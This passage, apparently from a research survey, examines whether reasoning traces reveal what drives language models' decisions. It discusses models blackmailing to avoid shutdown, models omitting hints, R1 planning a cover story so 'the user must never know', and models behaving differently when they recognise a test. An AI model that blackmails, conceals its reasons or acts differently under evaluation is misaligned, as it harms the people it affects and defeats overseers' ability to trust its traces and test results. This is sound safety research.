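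Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance differently. They estimate how much the step changes the probability that the model reaches its eventual answer, and call this change the step's advantage. In one geometry problem, a general remark about checking the setup did not change this probability. A similar-looking remark about the coordinates of one point raised it from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a sign error.

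Advantage and removal-based measures can disagree. If a model is almost certain to write a sentence, the probability of the answer before that sentence already accounts for it, so the sentence's advantage is near zero even if removing it would change the answer. The blackmail result doesn't have this weakness, since Macar and colleagues compared runs with and without the idea. But Du and colleagues also found that language models asked to pick out the important steps from the text alone fell well short of the best achievable score, so a sentence about survival may stand out to a reader and still have little effect.

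### Sentences the model could have written itself

Macar and colleagues also tried to steer the models away from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences or proposed alternatives. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's trace or a different run of the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

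The off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the models went on to blackmail, but the on-policy sentences had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail entirely for some targets. The on-policy results support the claim that written deliberation takes part in the decision better than the planning scores do, because every on-policy candidate follows the same text, so the model's state is the same until it starts to write the new sentence.

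The researchers also checked whether the model changed its plan immediately after a sentence was inserted, both here and in a related whistleblowing scenario. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
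| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones, but changed their plans at similar rates after both. These figures cover only the 128 characters on either side of the insertion, so they can't show whether a change lasted. Macar and colleagues report that models often ignored or quickly overwrote the off-policy sentences, which would explain why the final decision so rarely changed.

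Two examples show the difference in fit between inserted and resampled sentences. After a model wrote that only Johnson could start the wipe, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model went straight on to Johnson's keycard, since the previous sentence contained nothing to be unsure about. In another run, the model wrote that Johnson's lover might have the passcode. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", and the model then turned to writing to the board about the risks of the shutdown.

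A researcher who used only the handwritten sentences could easily have concluded that doubts and ethical concerns in a trace have no effect on blackmail. But resampled sentences aren't always more effective. On maths problems, models ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences and only 9.2% of handwritten ones, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on the surrounding text.

### When an edit changes how the model works

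An edit can also cause a model to stop using a step it normally uses. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found this in GPT-OSS-20B on sums of two three-digit numbers. They chose the task because the model might be able to do it with or without the written steps.

For 111 + 435, the trace reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611. If the model was using that number, it should have given 641 as the next sum. Across 256 problems, the model gave the sum implied by the edit only 21.1% of the time at this step. The usual interpretation is that the model relied little on this step.

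Kang and colleagues then looked at the network's attention pattern, which sets how much the processing at each position draws on each earlier position. They recorded the patterns from 20 other sums with unedited traces and forced the model to use them on the edited ones. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time. As a control, they forced it to use patterns from other edited traces, and it followed the edit only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention pattern didn't by itself cause the rise. The model probably relies on the number normally, but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong.

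Another test in the paper suggests why the number looked wrong. The trace contains 511 twice, first as the result of one sum and then as the start of the next. When the researchers changed only the first copy, the model followed the edit 9.4% of the time. When they changed both copies to match, it followed the edit every time. Changing only one copy creates a contradiction, which the model seems to resolve by going back to the original question. So how much a step appears to affect the answer can depend on whether the edit leaves the trace consistent.

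The 73.3% figure isn't a clean measurement of normal behaviour either, because forcing a model to use an old attention pattern may prevent it from checking its work. The effect was also weaker at most other steps. At the step where the model copies out the final sum, forcing either kind of pattern made it follow the edit less often.

When the researchers let the model continue freely after an edit, it usually still reached the right answer. In 44 of 60 hand-labelled continuations, it openly corrected the error. In six, it added a step that cancelled the error out, such as adding 500 and then subtracting 325 to make up for a wrong digit. In eight, it simply gave the right total, and in two it carried the error through to the answer. A test that checked only the final answer would count nearly all of these as evidence that the trace had no effect, including the 44 in which the model appears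 to have read the trace and fixed it.

Researchers can't rely on a model to tell them when someone has edited its reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four larger open models that their traces might have been altered. The models' judgments were only modestly better than chance, and often no better, even when the second half of the trace was missing. When told that a step had been inserted, the models could often find it if it was irrelevant to the problem, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step.

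Resampling avoids the kind of contradiction that affected the sums because the model writes the replacement itself. But it leaves the question and the earlier text in place, and a model can recover a motive from them just as it can recover a number.

### Motives without a sentence

Macar and colleagues call their self-preservation result a null finding, but they don't treat it as proof that the motive is absent. The scenario supplies the motive through emails announcing the wipe and instructions to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. The plan also contains the motive, since the threat is meant to make Johnson cancel the wipe. A trace may therefore contain a lot of reasoning aimed at survival even if it has no explicit statements about survival.

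Macar and colleagues reply that a model in a complicated situation has to write down its goals and conclusions, because it can't work everything out in a single forward pass. They argue that if writing about survival doesn't change what the model does, survival probably isn't very relevant. The need for writing is plausible for a long plan, but a model may be able to weigh one goal against one harm without it.

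Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested that kind of weighing. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct an assigned goal and had it choose between doing something harmful to protect the goal and refusing, which meant losing it. The model answered with one token, so it had no reasoning trace. In separate questions, it compared goals with goals and harms with harms, and the researchers used its answers to scale the goals by importance and the harms by severity. Together, the two scales explained over half the variation in the model's choices on conflicts that were not used in the fit. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important and less likely when the harm was more severe.

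So a goal can influence a harmful choice even when the model doesn't state it. The goals in this experiment came from the prompt and weren't about the model's own survival, so the experiment doesn't show that an unstated survival motive influenced the blackmail runs.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small case study of Google's Gemma 3 12B, looked for an internal cause of blackmail in the blackmail scenario. The model blackmailed in 67% of runs. A probe could predict whether it would do so only near the end of its reasoning, with an AUC of about 0.74, and steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect. The author then built another direction from 20 pairs of sentences, each describing the same situation in a desperate tone and a calm one. Steering towards calm cut the blackmail rate to 13%, and steering towards desperation raised it to 80%.

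The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the rise amounts to only two or three extra runs, since each condition had 15 to 20. There was no random steering of the same strength for comparison. At twice the strength, calm steering eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the outputs coherent, while steering in four random directions turned every output into nonsense. General disruption is therefore a less likely explanation for the calm result.

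Models may sometimes coerce people without either desperation or a wish to survive, which are different things. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an experiment by Gomez in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 used sensitive information coercively when nothing threatened them or their goals. Self-preservation therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for those models.

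The Gemma result suggests how a survival sentence could have no effect on the decision even if the state behind it does. If the sentence and the threat share a cause, removing the sentence would leave the threat in place, as Macar and colleagues found. But the steering could also have worked through the reasoning trace, by leading the model to write a calmer plan that it then followed. The case study didn't vary the state and the trace separately, so its results fit either explanation.

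## Hidden hints and inserted thoughts

In the blackmail runs, models wrote sentences about survival that barely affected what they did. In other cases, something changes a model's answer and the model doesn't mention it.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the models' answers followed these cues, but their written reasoning never mentioned them.

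In April 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It asked them test questions with and without a hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another was a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, along with the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the figures were 41% and 19%. Traces that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

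The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned using the hint in under 2% of traces. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

These results come from older models and are a poor guide to others. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models six kinds of hint and found that they acknowledged a hint that influenced their answer between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also depends on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

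Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of visible answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), breaks this down by model. GPT-OSS-120B's traces mentioned the hint in 93% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, but none of the 819 visible answers did.

The position paper *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviewed evidence of this kind and argued that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. Zaman and Srivastava reply that a reasoning trace may leave out a hint because any explanation is selective. They found that some omissions are partly due to chance. When they drew 16 traces per question from Gemma 3 4B, the probability that at least one mentioned the professor's hint rose to almost 90%. Other omissions were stable, and drawing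 more traces hardly raised the probability when the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside the suggested options.

To learn whether a trace affected the answer, researchers have to intervene on it.

### Writing a thought into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used a method they call Thought Injection. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein for the scientists. They then wrote an instruction to leave that item out into the model's reasoning trace, and let the model continue from there.

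The inserted sentence came in two versions. The plausible version gave a reason someone might hold, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The extreme version began "I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN" and then expressed hatred of humans.

DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B answered every request 100 times each with no insertion, with the plausible version and with the extreme one, for a total of 45,000 samples. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing, for example, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Another language model scored the replies, and its scores matched the majority verdict of three people on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

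| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, plausible | Item listed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible | Reason disclosed, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The insertions cut how often the item appeared by 56 to 93 percentage points. The request was the same each time, so the text in the trace must have caused the change, which means the trace took part in the decision in these runs.

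The later explanation came after the list, so it only recorded the decision, usually badly. For extreme insertions, non-disclosure averaged 92% across the three models and was 82% for Qwen3-235B.

### What the wrong explanations show

Some failures to disclose were vague statements rather than false ones, for example that there are many great scientists to choose from. In other replies, models gave specific reasons that can't be right, such as that Einstein's work mostly came before the 20th century.

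One R1 transcript shows how a false explanation can contain some truth. After the insertion, R1 noted that Alan Turing would add computer science to its list of scientists. When the user asked about Einstein, R1 cited the diversity of fields. That had influenced R1's choice of a replacement, but it wasn't why R1 left Einstein out.

The same transcript shows that a model can have the right reason available and withhold it. Before replying, R1 wrote a new reasoning trace in which it recalled leaving Einstein out because it resented humanity. It then planned a respectable cover story and wrote that "the user must never know". The trace was accurate about the reason, but the visible reply was false. But the prompt had told R1 that its thinking was private, and the inserted text had described the omission as R1's own decision. This setup encouraged concealment, so the transcript is weak evidence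 about how often models conceal reasons without such prompting.

The disclosure rates are also uncertain, because Hao and colleagues give conflicting accounts of when they asked the follow-up question. One passage says they asked it only when the item was missing, and another says they asked it after all 30,000 runs with an insertion. If they always asked, the models sometimes had to explain an omission that hadn't happened, which would lower the disclosure rate. Counting only lists that lacked the item could raise R1's rate from 35% to as much as 63% for plausible insertions, but from 5% to at most 7% for extreme ones, so the result for extreme insertions is much more reliable.

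Disclosure of a plausible reason is also ambiguous. A model that cites concerns about sugar for leaving out Coca-Cola may be reporting the inserted reason or guessing, since sugar is an obvious objection. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same difficulty about people. Hatred of humans would be a very unlikely guess, so the few disclosures of extreme reasons are better evidence that a model drew on the earlier trace.

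Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's activations, as it explained itself, correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy (up to 0.56) and less strongly with directions for dishonesty and evil. They interpret this as a sign that non-disclosure is a structured behaviour. But all the explanations they examined followed an insertion, and a polite reply to any complaint about a list might produce the same pattern.

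### Moving a biased trace to a clean question

Thought Injection uses sentences that researchers wrote, while a different experiment by Macar and colleagues used traces that a model wrote under the influence of a hint.

Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge exam. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers kept 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one reasoning trace that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

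Next came the transplant. They cut the trace after its first sentence, put that sentence into a prompt containing the question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this after the second sentence, the third, and so on to the end. If $q$ is the question without the hint, $c_1, \dots, c_i$ are the first $i$ sentences of the hinted trace and $X$ is the suggested answer, the influence carried by those sentences is

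$$\Delta_i = P(X \mid q, c_1, \dots, c_i) - P(X \mid q).$$

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a 2025 post about an earlier version of the experiment, illustrates this with a trace of 30 sentences. Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 10% of the time on the clean question, and 30% of the time when the first eight sentences of the hinted trace are added to it. Those eight sentences then raise the rate by 20 percentage points. The model can't be responding to the hint, because the new prompt doesn't contain it.

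In the experiment, the suggested answer became more likely as the transplanted portion grew, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each step, a model can vary which fact it recalls, how it phrases it and whether it reconsiders. A hint could make sentences that support the suggested answer somewhat more likely, and many small shifts would add up to a different answer. Consistent with this, the word "Wait", which often opens a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

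A rising curve isn't enough to prove this account, because the researchers chose traces that had ended in the suggested answer. If a hint raises the rate of that answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the traces that reach it might have done so without the hint, and transplanting one of those would also produce a rising curve. In the post, the sentences that most increased the suggested answer also tended to be those the hint had made more likely, which supports the account by connecting the hint to the particular text that moved the answer.

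A hint can therefore influence a trace that never mentions it, which makes bad reasoning harder to catch by reading traces. In informal tests described in the post, leading models often agreed with the flawed logic of a hinted trace, even though they could easily answer the question on their own. A simple classifier that only counted words could tell hinted traces from unhinted ones 65–75% of the time, so the traces do differ, but in small ways spread across the text.

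### How much of the influence goes through the text

The transplant measures only the path through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava also measured the direct path, by adding the hint to the question while keeping the trace that the model had written without it. Most of the influence usually bypassed the trace when metadata gave the answer away, but usually went through the trace when the hint was the black squares. For Qwen-3-32B, the trace written under the metadata hint made the suggested answer less likely, so the two paths had opposite effects.

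Their results call for some caution because the language model that checked the traces for mentions of the hint found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. Some traces classed as silent may therefore have named the hint. Macar and colleagues picked out their silent traces by hand.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the transplant on 40 silent traces from the same small model. In half the traces, the misleading cue was a bare assertion of the wrong answer, and in the other half it was a made-up clinical claim supporting that answer. In the typical trace, the transplanted text made the wrong answer at least 50% likely about 35% of the way through with the clinical claim, but only 72% of the way through with the bare assertion. A false fact may shape the reasoning from early on, while a suggested answer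 may mainly affect how the model concludes. But Linzmayer and Elhadad had no ordinary traces for comparison, and they acknowledge that the later rise may just reflect when models normally commit to an answer.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. The résumés were identical apart from names that suggested a Black woman or a White man. Models almost never give ethnicity or gender as a reason in their traces in such tests, but the names changed how often Qwen3-8B made other remarks, such as that an applicant was too senior for the role. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision. This estimate comes from a regression, which is weaker evidence of causation than a transplant. If the estimate is roughly right, the bias affected the decision mostly through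 remarks that looked like ordinary reasons.

### Obedience to inserted text

Thought Injection may show only that models follow instructions. The inserted sentence tells the model to leave out a named item, and a model trained to follow instructions might comply wherever the sentence appears. A case study by Hao and colleagues supports this objection. They asked R1 for the five most important American presidents and placed a hostile instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the trace. R1 left Lincoln out each time, and only its explanation changed with the placement. When the instruction was in the user's message, R1 replied that the user had asked for the omission, but in the other two cases it made up historical criteria.

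Models may also process inserted text differently from their own. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B could report that someone else had written the start of its answer. It apparently did so by comparing the text with an intention it had stored while reading the question. When the experimenters replaced that intention with one that matched the inserted text, the model became less likely to notice the insertion. Napa and colleagues found that such detection is far from reliable. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) adds that asking a model directly whether it noticed tampering is a flawed test, because models tend to say yes.

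The transplant experiment largely avoids the objection about orders. The model wrote every transplanted sentence itself while working on the same question, and none of them specified which answer to choose. A hint usually just makes some sentences more likely, so the model could have written much the same text without one. The transplants are therefore less prone to the distortion that handwritten sentences caused in the blackmail runs.

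The objection still partly applies near the end of a trace, where the text often states the answer, so the early cuts are better evidence. In the medical traces with a made-up clinical claim, the wrong answer had typically reached a probability of 50% with nearly two-thirds of the reasoning still to be written.

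## Remarks that a situation may be a test

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) includes 180 runs of the blackmail scenario with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of the runs it wrote that the scenario was a test, usually near the start of its reasoning. If it behaved well because it thought the situation was fake, the result is a poor guide to what it would do in a real company.

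Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A remark such as "this looks like a test" is a self-report of that recognition. If a model makes such a remark and then declines to blackmail someone, its decision could depend on the remark, on the recognition behind it, or on neither, since the model may simply object to blackmail.

Developers often track evaluation awareness by counting a model's remarks that it may be in a test, but the count can fall while recognition rises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results. The rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. When the testers asked after an interaction, the rate at which the model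 identified an evaluation rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. The question itself may have prompted some of that recognition, so these figures don't show that Opus 4.6 recognized the tests while working on them.

### Spoken, implied and silent routes

Recognition of a test can affect behaviour by three routes.

```
              ┌──► "this looks like a test" ──► behaviour    (spoken)
recognition ──┼──► other changes in the trace ─► behaviour   (implied)
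              └────────────────────────────────► behaviour   (silent)
```

On the spoken route, the model writes the remark and then acts on it. On the implied route, recognizing a possible test changes other parts of the reasoning trace, such as how much the model writes about potential harm, but the trace doesn't mention a test. Hidden hints worked this way in the transplant experiments. On the silent route, the model's activations affect what it does regardless of how the trace is worded. Deleting the remark blocks only the spoken route.

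In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, Montoya, Haskins and Adams show how much test-specific behavior can remain once a model's remarks about being tested are gone. They studied models trained to use type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. They are harmless and easy to count, so extra type hints can serve as a sign that the model is treating the task as a test.

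The researchers resampled the reasoning traces until their detector found no mention of evaluation. A model based on Nvidia's Nemotron still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts. The gap was 65.3 points in a smaller model based on Qwen3.5. At least part of the behaviour therefore didn't depend on the spoken route. The experiment doesn't separate the other two routes, because the context could still have influenced the reasoning in the resampled traces. The gaps show that a model can act on a recognition it doesn't mention, but they don't measure how often ordinary models do so, because training had created the link between tests and type hints.

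### Adding and removing the remark

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) ran the broadest test of the spoken route, using eight open-weight reasoning models and four 500-item benchmarks on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. In one experiment, they inserted a sentence about being evaluated into reasoning traces that had none, and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a sentence about the model's own thinking that was unrelated to evaluation. In another experiment, they cut traces just before the first remark about evaluation and resampled until the model finished without making one. As a control, they resampled from just after the remark.

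*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) measures how much the mix of answers changes when remarks that the situation may be a test are inserted into the reasoning trace or removed from it. It uses Cohen's ω, which is 0 when nothing changes. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. ω was at most 0.06 when remarks were inserted partway through the trace and at most 0.12 when they were removed. Even in a plain comparison, runs that happened to contain a remark differed from runs that didn't by at most 3.7 percentage points.

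Some effects were larger than these averages. When Knecht and colleagues inserted the remark at the very start of the trace, noncommittal answers to the political questions rose by 11.3 points. Inserting it a third of the way through had almost no effect. They suggest that models commit to an answer early and remark on the test afterwards. The models' shifts also partly cancelled out in the average, because GPT-OSS-120B moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers while the other models that moved became more noncommittal.

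Aranguri and Bloom (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. They studied Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests written like attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They compared continuations that started just before a remark with ones that started just after it. According to Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, they found that the remark itself made the model more likely to refuse. Bharadwaj adds that newer open-weight models make such remarks more often, so the remarks could account for part of an apparent gain in safety between versions.

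Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, which a model hides from the people overseeing it. They too edited the reasoning traces, and found that reasoning about evaluation made covert actions less common. Such remarks can therefore affect behaviour in at least some settings.

### What the model thinks is being tested

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all remarks as the same. Zhuang and Aranguri separated remarks that the user was testing capabilities, such as following complicated instructions, from remarks that the user was testing safety, such as whether the model would refuse. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 FORTRESS requests that produced the most remarks.

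| Remark in the trace | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Capabilities being tested | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Safety being tested | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of something unspecified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The requests that prompt safety remarks may also be ones the model would refuse anyway, so these rates don't show that the remarks caused the refusals. To test whether they did, Zhuang and Aranguri took one trace without a remark for each of 52 requests, replaced a sentence with a remark they chose, and sampled 50 continuations. In their main comparison, the model's compliance rate was 21.9 percentage points higher after a remark that the user was testing its ability to follow complex instructions than after a remark that the user was testing its ability to refuse. One passage of the paper reverses the direction of the effects for individual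 remarks, but the abstract and the discussion agree with the direction given here. They found mostly the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on OLMo-3-32B-Think, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The size of the effect is notable because the inserted sentences were off-policy, which makes models more likely to ignore them. But the sentences mentioned refusal as well as a test, and mentioning refusal alone might have had a similar effect. The result shows that the content of the trace influenced the decision, but doesn't establish that the belief about being tested was responsible.

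Zhuang and Aranguri also tried removing naturally occurring remarks, following Aranguri and Bloom's method. In Qwen3-32B, 66% of the continuations that started before the remark produced another of the same kind, more than half of them within a single sentence. The request and the earlier reasoning evidently led the model to make the remark. Because most of the "before" continuations also contained one, comparing them with the "after" continuations could show little about the remark's effect. Knecht and colleagues had the same problem and often reached their limit of 20 attempts without getting a remark-free trace.

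### A mediation effect that disappeared

Jonnalagadda used a system prompt, instead of edits to the trace, to tell the model that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review its answers and compare them with its behaviour in deployment. On a mixed set of 500 questions, this raised the share of Qwen3-235B's traces containing a remark that the situation may be a test from 7% to 45%.

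Jonnalagadda compared two groups of safety questions to estimate how much of the prompt's effect on refusals went through the remarks. The added text led the model to make a remark in one group, while in the other it made none with or without the text. Refusals rose by 22.2 points more in the group with new remarks, which suggested that the remark took part in the decision.

Jonnalagadda then preregistered a repeat and ran it on 200 new safety questions. This time the difference was −1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −17.5 to 13.9.

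Among questions with no remark, the comparison group, refusals rose by only 1.6 points in the original sample but by 21.7 in the repeat. Adding back the differences between the groups gives the rise among questions with new remarks, which was about 24 points originally and 20 in the repeat. The similarity of these two rises suggests that the original effect depended on an unusually small rise in the comparison group, which had 62 questions. The effect also depended on how a remark was defined, since the same data showed no effect under an earlier scoring rule.

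The repeat doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because its confidence interval is wide. But even if the repeat had succeeded, the remark and the refusal could still have a shared cause, because the same processing produces both, as Jonnalagadda points out.

The added text clearly changed behaviour even when a model made no remark, though not always in the same direction. On questions where Claude Opus 4.7 made no remark either way, its refusal rate fell from 58.5% to 24.6%, possibly because it took the comparison with deployment as a cue to behave as it normally would. When Jonnalagadda later tested the prompt's three claims separately, none had a clear effect.

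### Changing the state behind the remark

Anthropic's experiment directly targeted the model's recognition that a situation may be a test. The researchers used a tool that ranks the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything in the blackmail scenario, the tool found "fake" and "fictional", as well as "leverage" and "threat". The researchers listed words that clearly meant something was artificial, including "simulation", "mock" and "benchmark", and ablated the corresponding directions at every position in the text. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

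The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. In some of those 13 runs, the model treated the shutdown as real and concluded that blackmail was its only viable option. In most of the other runs, it still declined on ethical grounds, reasoning, for example, that "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation".

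An increase from 0 to 13 is too large to be due to chance, although all the runs came from six closely related prompts. Recognition, or something else the same directions represent, was preventing blackmail in a small minority of runs. The ablated runs were compared with unaltered runs, not with runs that had lost an equal number of unrelated words, so part of the increase could come from general damage to the model. The ablation also removed both the recognition and the remark, so it can't show whether the model needed to write "this is a test" to refrain from blackmail.

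Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, did try to separate the two. They worked mainly with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, and looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning traces. They then held each of those neurons at its average activity in the other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons this way cut the share of traces with a remark from as much as 51.8% to at most 1.4% in every model and benchmark they tried. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

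Refusals also fell on questions where the loss of a remark can't explain the change. On a set of questions whose traces contained no remark with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. When random neurons were fixed instead, the rate was 54.5%.

The same neurons might push the model towards refusal whether or not it recognizes a test. To check, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved whatever the affected layers contributed along a direction associated with refusal. They could then split the total change into three parts. Let $R_0$ be the ordinary refusal rate, $R_1$ the rate with the neurons fixed, and $R_2$ the rate with the neurons fixed but the refusal component preserved. For run $q$, let $a_q$ be 1 if the model ordinarily refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c_q$ be the same for the version that preserves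 the refusal component. If $T$ is the set of runs that ordinarily contain a remark and $n$ is the number of runs, then

$$R_1 - R_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q \in T}(c_q - a_q) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q \notin T}(c_q - a_q) + (R_1 - R_2).$$

The sum over runs in $T$, which is the most that the remark's text could explain, was 4–10% of the fall, with confidence intervals that included zero. The sum over the other runs, which covers unspoken recognition and any other internal changes, was 39–47%. The last term, the direct push towards refusal, was 48–57%.

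The remark's share of the total effect is small, but that share depends on how often the model makes remarks, so a remark can still matter in the runs where it appears. Suppose that 15% of runs contain a remark and that removing it accounts for one point of a ten-point fall in refusals. That is only 10% of the fall, but removing the remark lowered the refusal rate by nearly seven points in the runs that had one.

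Another result from the paper is harder to explain if the remark has a strong effect. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for software agents, fixing only 1,000 neurons made the remarks much less common but left refusals near their usual level.

The largest share can be interpreted in two ways, and in both, the same neurons contribute to the remark and the refusal. A neuron may become active because the model has recognized a test, and then push the model to refuse, in which case recognition takes part in the decision. Or the neuron may respond to something else in a harmful request, such as its suspicious style. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations.

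Steering studies have the same problem. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered models towards and away from awareness of a test and found that the models' behaviour on safety tasks changed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the size and direction of the change varied between models. If a steering direction overlaps with one for refusal, steering can change the refusal rate without changing the model's assessment of its situation.

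Steering can also produce the remarks. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator. Steering towards the evaluator side made remarks more common or more explicit, raising their score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, however, the strength of this internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would lead to a remark. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of all six models, and for most of the models a random direction could do as well. At least 93.9% of the responses scored 0 for remarks, so there was little variation to predict. Even so, the lack of a remark is very weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized a test.

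### Looking for recognition that goes unspoken

To measure the silent route, researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test without mentioning it. For this purpose, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. They then used the sign as a label for unspoken recognition.

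With no system prompt, the sign appeared in 90.8% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and 7.7% of answers to ordinary user requests. It never appeared in answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the system prompt identified the model as one of those in the documents and stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94.3% of HarmBench answers.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They used ten probes, 22 scores based on the word-ranking tool that Anthropic had used, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods consistently beat chance.

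Anthropic had gotten better results with that tool on Opus 4.6. A simple score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" agreed fairly well with another internal method about where the model had silently recognized a test (AUC 0.853). The score also fell when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. But both methods read activations, so they could share the same errors. Montoya and colleagues' probes also did reasonably well on models trained to treat tests and deployment differently, with an AUC of 0.81 for the Nemotron model and 0.71 for the Qwen model.

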